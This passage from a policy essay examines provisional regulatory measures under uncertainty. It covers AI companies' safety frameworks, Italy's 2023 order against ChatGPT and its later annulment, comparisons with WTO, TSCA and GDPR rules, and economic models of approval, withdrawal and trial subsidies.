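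The companies have a reasonable case for being able to revise their rules. Anthropic says the question of which safeguards a model needs is "far from solved", and that it expects to learn from operating them. OpenAI says it published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached these levels, to have a guide when they did. Both companies use outside testers and publish some of their reasoning. They also acted on Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra before they had proof. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classing ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

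These cases show that companies will take precautions that still let them sell the product. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but the model was available less than four weeks after the first warning. A long pause would cost a company far more, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment to such a pause.

A serious argument against one company pausing on its own is that, if a competitor would soon release an equally dangerous model, the pause prevents little harm but the company still loses a great deal. In the cost rule, *L* falls while *C* stays the same, so a pause is justified only at a much higher probability of danger. A rule that bound every developer would remove most of this problem. The problem is also a reason to give the decision to someone other than the developer, as the EU has partly done by allowing the Commission to evaluate models and demand safeguards.

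Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests, and that independent experts review them. Under their proposal, development would halt if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or the developer could not justify the assumptions. The review would be useful even without the power to halt development, because outsiders could see why a company trusted a low score. The halting rule is much more demanding. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify several of the assumptions about models acting on their own, so a strict version of the rule could stop advanced development before any test had found a danger.

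## How provisional measures end

A provisional measure may never get a second review. Anthropic set no date for deciding whether Claude Opus 4 had needed its extra safeguards, and many collective actions settle before a court considers decertification. Whether a review takes place depends largely on the rules set at the start, which determine when the measure expires, what happens if nobody has decided by then, who must prove what, who produces and pays for the evidence, and who can insist on a review.

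### Deadlines, defaults and burdens

A deadline achieves little unless missing it has a consequence. NHTSA routinely misses its own targets, and its investigations carry on. A default rule determines what happens when time runs out: the measure may lapse, continue or become settled. Under the EU's AI Act, a national ban becomes settled if nobody objects within three months.

The cost rule can help decide whether measures should lapse or continue by default if nobody ever reviews them. If the 235 measures in the worked example are suspensions, they do more harm than good without review, so they should lapse. If they are notices, they should continue. They would cost only 190 in the unfounded cases, and even if each notice in the 45 real cases avoided a loss of only 5, they would avoid 225 in total.

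Whether a restriction expires or continues by default also affects how companies and authorities behave. If it expires after six months and the company holds the relevant records, the company can escape the restriction by handing them over slowly. The law can prevent this by pausing the six-month period while the company's answers are overdue. If the restriction instead continues until someone lifts it, a company with good evidence of safety will produce that evidence quickly, but the authority has little reason to hurry. A company's silence is then weak evidence of danger, although a small company may be silent because it can't afford the tests.

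The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is still unclear at the review. It does not have to fall on the party that produces the evidence. A law can make a developer run and pay for a study while the authority has to prove the danger from the results. This suits AI because developers have the data and access to their own systems. However, the authority should approve the design of the study, since a developer could choose a test that its product is likely to pass.

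The right to demand a review matters most for people who don't benefit from the default. A company under a restriction will usually ask for a review. If the product stays on sale, the people it may be injuring need a way to force a decision, and they often have less money and information than the company.

### What delay is worth to a company

Suppose a product earns its maker 10 million a month, and the maker thinks there is a 40% chance that a required study will force it off the market. Each month of delay is worth 4 million to the maker on average. A fine of 1 million a month would hurry only companies that put the chance below 10%, so it would have the least effect on those that most expect a bad result. Suspending sales when the study is late would cost the maker the full 10 million a month, so it would do better to finish on time.

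An authority can also require a company to start gathering the evidence before granting what the company wants. Since the 2022 reform, for example, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. Neither method works well if the evidence is late for reasons outside the company's control, such as a shortage of patients. An authority therefore needs some power to grant extensions, and companies will try to get them.

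### Food, chemicals and personal data

The World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement normally requires governments to base health rules for imported food, animals and plants on a scientific risk assessment. Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally on the available information when "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". The government must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

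Under WTO rules, a government that restricts trade provisionally has to look for the missing evidence, but the measure does not lapse if it fails to do so. Another member government has to bring a dispute, which an exporter cannot do alone. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Japan's requirement to test quarantine treatments separately on each variety of certain fruits. It held that a reasonable period for reviewing a measure depends on the circumstances, including how difficult the missing information is to obtain. Japan had not sought the right information, which would have been relatively easy to collect. The ruling came almost two years after the United States began the dispute, so a flexible deadline can leave an unjustified measure in force for a long time.

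The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) sets a lower threshold for testing a chemical than for restricting it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order tests of a chemical that "may present an unreasonable risk" if existing information is insufficient and testing is necessary. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), a federal appeals court accepted that the testing standard requires a more-than-theoretical basis for suspicion, not proof that a risk is more likely than not. The companies that make or process the chemical must conduct and pay for the tests. To restrict a chemical already in use, the EPA must determine that it "presents" an unreasonable risk.

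An existing chemical normally stays on sale while the EPA reviews it. Since 2016 the EPA has had about three years to evaluate a chemical's risk and two more to issue a final rule, with possible extensions. Missing a deadline does not restrict the chemical, though people can sue to make the agency act. In contrast, a company cannot start making a new chemical until the EPA has reviewed it, and if information is insufficient, the EPA must limit or prohibit the chemical as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. Doubt about an existing chemical leads to tests, but the same doubt can keep a new one off the market, so only the new chemical's maker has a strong reason to provide data quickly.

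The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the firmest deadline. The authority in the country where a company has its EU base normally leads cross-border cases. In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 lets another authority act alone on its own territory for up to three months. If that authority wants final measures urgently, it can ask the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, for a binding decision within two weeks.

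In 2021 the European Data Protection Board refused Hamburg's request for final measures over Facebook's use of WhatsApp data, because Hamburg had not shown an infringement or sufficient urgency. In 2023 Norway temporarily banned Meta's behavioural advertising, and the Board told the Irish authority to impose a lasting ban across Europe shortly before the Norwegian ban expired. The short time limit on provisional measures forced a decision in both cases. An authority would find that limit harder to meet if it first had to run a long study.

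| | SPS Article 5.7 | TSCA, chemicals already in use | GDPR Article 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step | Restrict imports | Order tests | Restrict use of data in one country |
| Who must produce more evidence | The government that acted | The companies | The authority, if it wants final measures |
| Time limit | "Reasonable period" | Several years for evaluation and a final rule | Three months |
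| If nobody acts further | Restriction continues | Chemical stays on sale | Restriction lapses |
| Who can press for a decision | Another WTO member | Anyone, by petition | The authority, through the Board |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT on limited evidence in 2023. On 20 March a software fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed payment details. Ten days later the Garante's president issued an urgent order that stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy during the authority's investigation. The Garante relied on press reports and its own check (Garante Privacy, 2023). It cited a lack of information for people whose data OpenAI used, no appropriate legal basis for training on that data, inaccurate answers about people, and no check on users' ages.

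The president had acted without the Garante's four-member board, and the order would lapse unless the board approved it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). The board approved it after nine days. This review involved more people but did not set a second threshold, and the order had no expiry date after that. The three-month limit in Article 66 did not apply, because OpenAI had no base in the EU and the Garante could use its ordinary powers.

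OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to IRIS Legal Observations. On 11 April, Italy's data protection authority set nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and promised to suspend its ban once OpenAI had met the seven due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data for training, let them object, and offer a way to correct or delete false information. It also had to change its stated legal basis and ask users their age. The other two conditions, a plan for stronger age checks and a public information campaign, had later deadlines.

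On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the seven conditions, and the Garante allowed the service to return (IAPP, *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*). The ban lasted about four weeks and ended because OpenAI changed the service, before anyone had decided whether the original suspicions were correct. Some of the changes were modest. The age check relied on the date of birth that users entered, and OpenAI said it was still working on how to correct false statements about people.

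Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with making OpenAI act within weeks, and says regulators' pressure led to changes that would not have happened voluntarily. The timing supports much of this, especially for the age check and the tools for people who did not use ChatGPT. But OpenAI told the Garante that it had begun documenting its legal basis in January 2023 and had created an online objection form for users in February. The ban probably hastened some changes OpenAI was already planning.

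### What the Garante later found

The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned. The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024 and reached its decision that November, 583 days after the urgent order. The decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), confirmed only some of the suspicions.

| Suspicion in March 2023 | Conclusion in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| People did not receive proper information about the use of their data | Violation |
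| No appropriate legal basis for training | Violation, because OpenAI could not prove that it had identified a legal basis before it began using the data |
| No check on users' ages | Violation, but the Garante dropped a related charge about children's consent |
| Inaccurate answers about people | No decision; the Garante sent the file to Ireland |

The burden of proof mattered to the finding on legal basis because the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply. OpenAI produced a draft assessment from February 2023 and an undated document, but neither showed that the company had settled the question of its legal basis before launching ChatGPT in November 2022. This finding is narrower than the original claim that no appropriate legal basis existed. It is evidence that OpenAI broke a legal duty, but it does not measure how much harm anyone suffered.

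The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Of this, €9 million was for the three violations in the table and €320,000 was for failing to report the March data breach to the Garante. The remaining €5.68 million, 38% of the total, was for running an inadequate information campaign that the Garante had not agreed to. This broke a condition of the ban's suspension and was not something the Garante had suspected in March.

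### A fine annulled on competence

OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which protected both sides while the case continued. A year later, Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

The reason was a change in OpenAI's corporate structure. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its EU base. The judge held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland, since it had not yet made a final decision. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then, but the judge found no legal basis for treating these differently from continuing violations, and thought that doing so would make it unclear which authority was in charge.

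*Establish, Then Escape?* disputes the ruling. It argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there, so no authority could punish violations from the launch period. A company under investigation in several countries could then open a subsidiary shortly before the first fine and end all the cases. The judge's rule makes clear where pending cases should go, but the judgment does not explain how Ireland would gain power over the earlier conduct. The Garante could still appeal in March 2026, when Cross-Border Data Forum discussed the ruling.

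The Garante's delay was decisive. Ireland recognised the subsidiary almost 11 months after the urgent order and only 20 days after the Garante brought its charges. If the Garante had reached a final decision by then, this ground of appeal would not have been available. The annulment leaves the suspicions unproved in court, but it does not show that the 2023 order was a false alarm.

In 2024 Meta agreed to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts after talks with the Irish data protection authority. It resumed nearly a year later with stronger safeguards, after the European Data Protection Board had issued an opinion on AI training. The Irish authority also took X to court over its use of posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Italy's ban on the Chinese AI service DeepSeek, which had failed to engage with the GDPR's requirements, was still in force in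 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. An open-ended ban gives a company good reason to cooperate, but if it doesn't, the ban can become permanent without a second review.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) presents an economic model of how the prospect of a later review should affect the first decision about an activity whose value is uncertain. Before introducing the activity, someone pays for experiments and decides whether to keep experimenting, give up or go ahead. Once it is introduced, people keep learning about it, perhaps at a different speed, for as long as it continues, and enough bad news leads to its withdrawal.

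A company making these choices seeks profit and may neglect effects on others. A 2018 draft by Henry and colleagues examines three ways to correct this. Approval rules determine when the company may introduce the activity, withdrawal rules determine when it must stop, and liability makes it pay for harm.

Henry and colleagues conclude that the best combination of approval, withdrawal and liability depends on how much the activity benefits other people. If the benefits are large, the law should shield companies from liability, because liability would discourage useful activities. If they are small, liability is useful because it discourages excessive experimentation. Where the law requires approval, the standard should be lenient. A strict standard can make experiments so long and expensive that a company abandons a good product, and a regulator can still withdraw a bad product later.

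That last reason depends on how quickly the regulator can withdraw a product. Suppose a product would be sold for five years. It would bring a benefit of 10 a year if it is good and a harm of 15 a year if it is bad. If the regulator could never withdraw it, approval would be worthwhile only if the product had at least a 60% chance of being good. If the regulator could reliably identify and remove a bad product after one year, the threshold would fall to 23%. If removal took three years, it would be 47%. A regulator that approves products leniently but withdraws them slowly therefore takes on the risks of early approval without much of the protection that withdrawal can provide.

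A later review can also do harm. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) models a regulator that learns more about an activity only after a company undertakes it, when undoing it is costly. Two merged companies, for example, may have closed offices and combined their staff. Under some conditions in the model, the regulator should promise not to reopen an approval. Such a promise would be risky for AI systems whose dangers appear only in use, especially when a software update or a restriction can limit the harm at little cost.

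### Who pays for the evidence

A company may also fail to produce evidence because testing costs too much. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a regulator that repays a fixed share of a drug company's trial costs if it approves the drug. The company runs trials one at a time, shows the regulator each result, and then decides whether to run another or give up. The regulator multiplies the e-values from the trials and approves the drug if the product reaches 20. Under this rule, a drug that is no better than the required standard has at most a 5% chance of approval.

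The model assumes that the company revises its beliefs correctly after each result and maximises its expected profit. The regulator announces the subsidy in advance and knows how much the company would earn from approval. If the regulator raises the subsidy slightly, it often pays more for the same trials. At certain levels, though, the company changes its plans, for instance by continuing after a disappointing trial. The best subsidy is always zero or one of these levels, and Artola Velasco and colleagues give a method for finding it.

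They tested the idea in a simulation of antibiotic development. The drug cured 65% of patients, against a required standard of 50%, but nobody knew this at the start. The company could run up to four trials of at most 200 patients, each costing $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient. In a full-sized first trial, 128 cures would be enough for approval. Four full-sized trials would cost about $248 million, more than the $240 million the company expected to earn from sales. It might therefore give up on a good drug after bad luck in the early trials.

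When approval was worth $2 billion to society, the best subsidy was 10.8% of the trial costs. It reduced the probability that the company would give up by about 22% and raised the net benefit to society by about 5.5%. Allowing several trials had a much larger effect. The staged scheme raised the net benefit by more than 35% compared with a single trial of up to 800 patients, even when the single trial also had the best possible subsidy.

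These gains come from a simulation of one effective drug. The model also counts the full benefit to society whenever the regulator approves a drug, even one that does not work, so it limits the number of mistaken approvals but not the harm they do. The company cannot sell the drug during the trials, which gives it a reason to finish them, whereas a developer whose AI system is already on sale has less reason to look for evidence against it. A subsidy paid only after a favourable result would weaken that reason further, so a regulator investigating a suspected harm should either pay for the tests whatever they find, or choose the testers and require the developer to pay.
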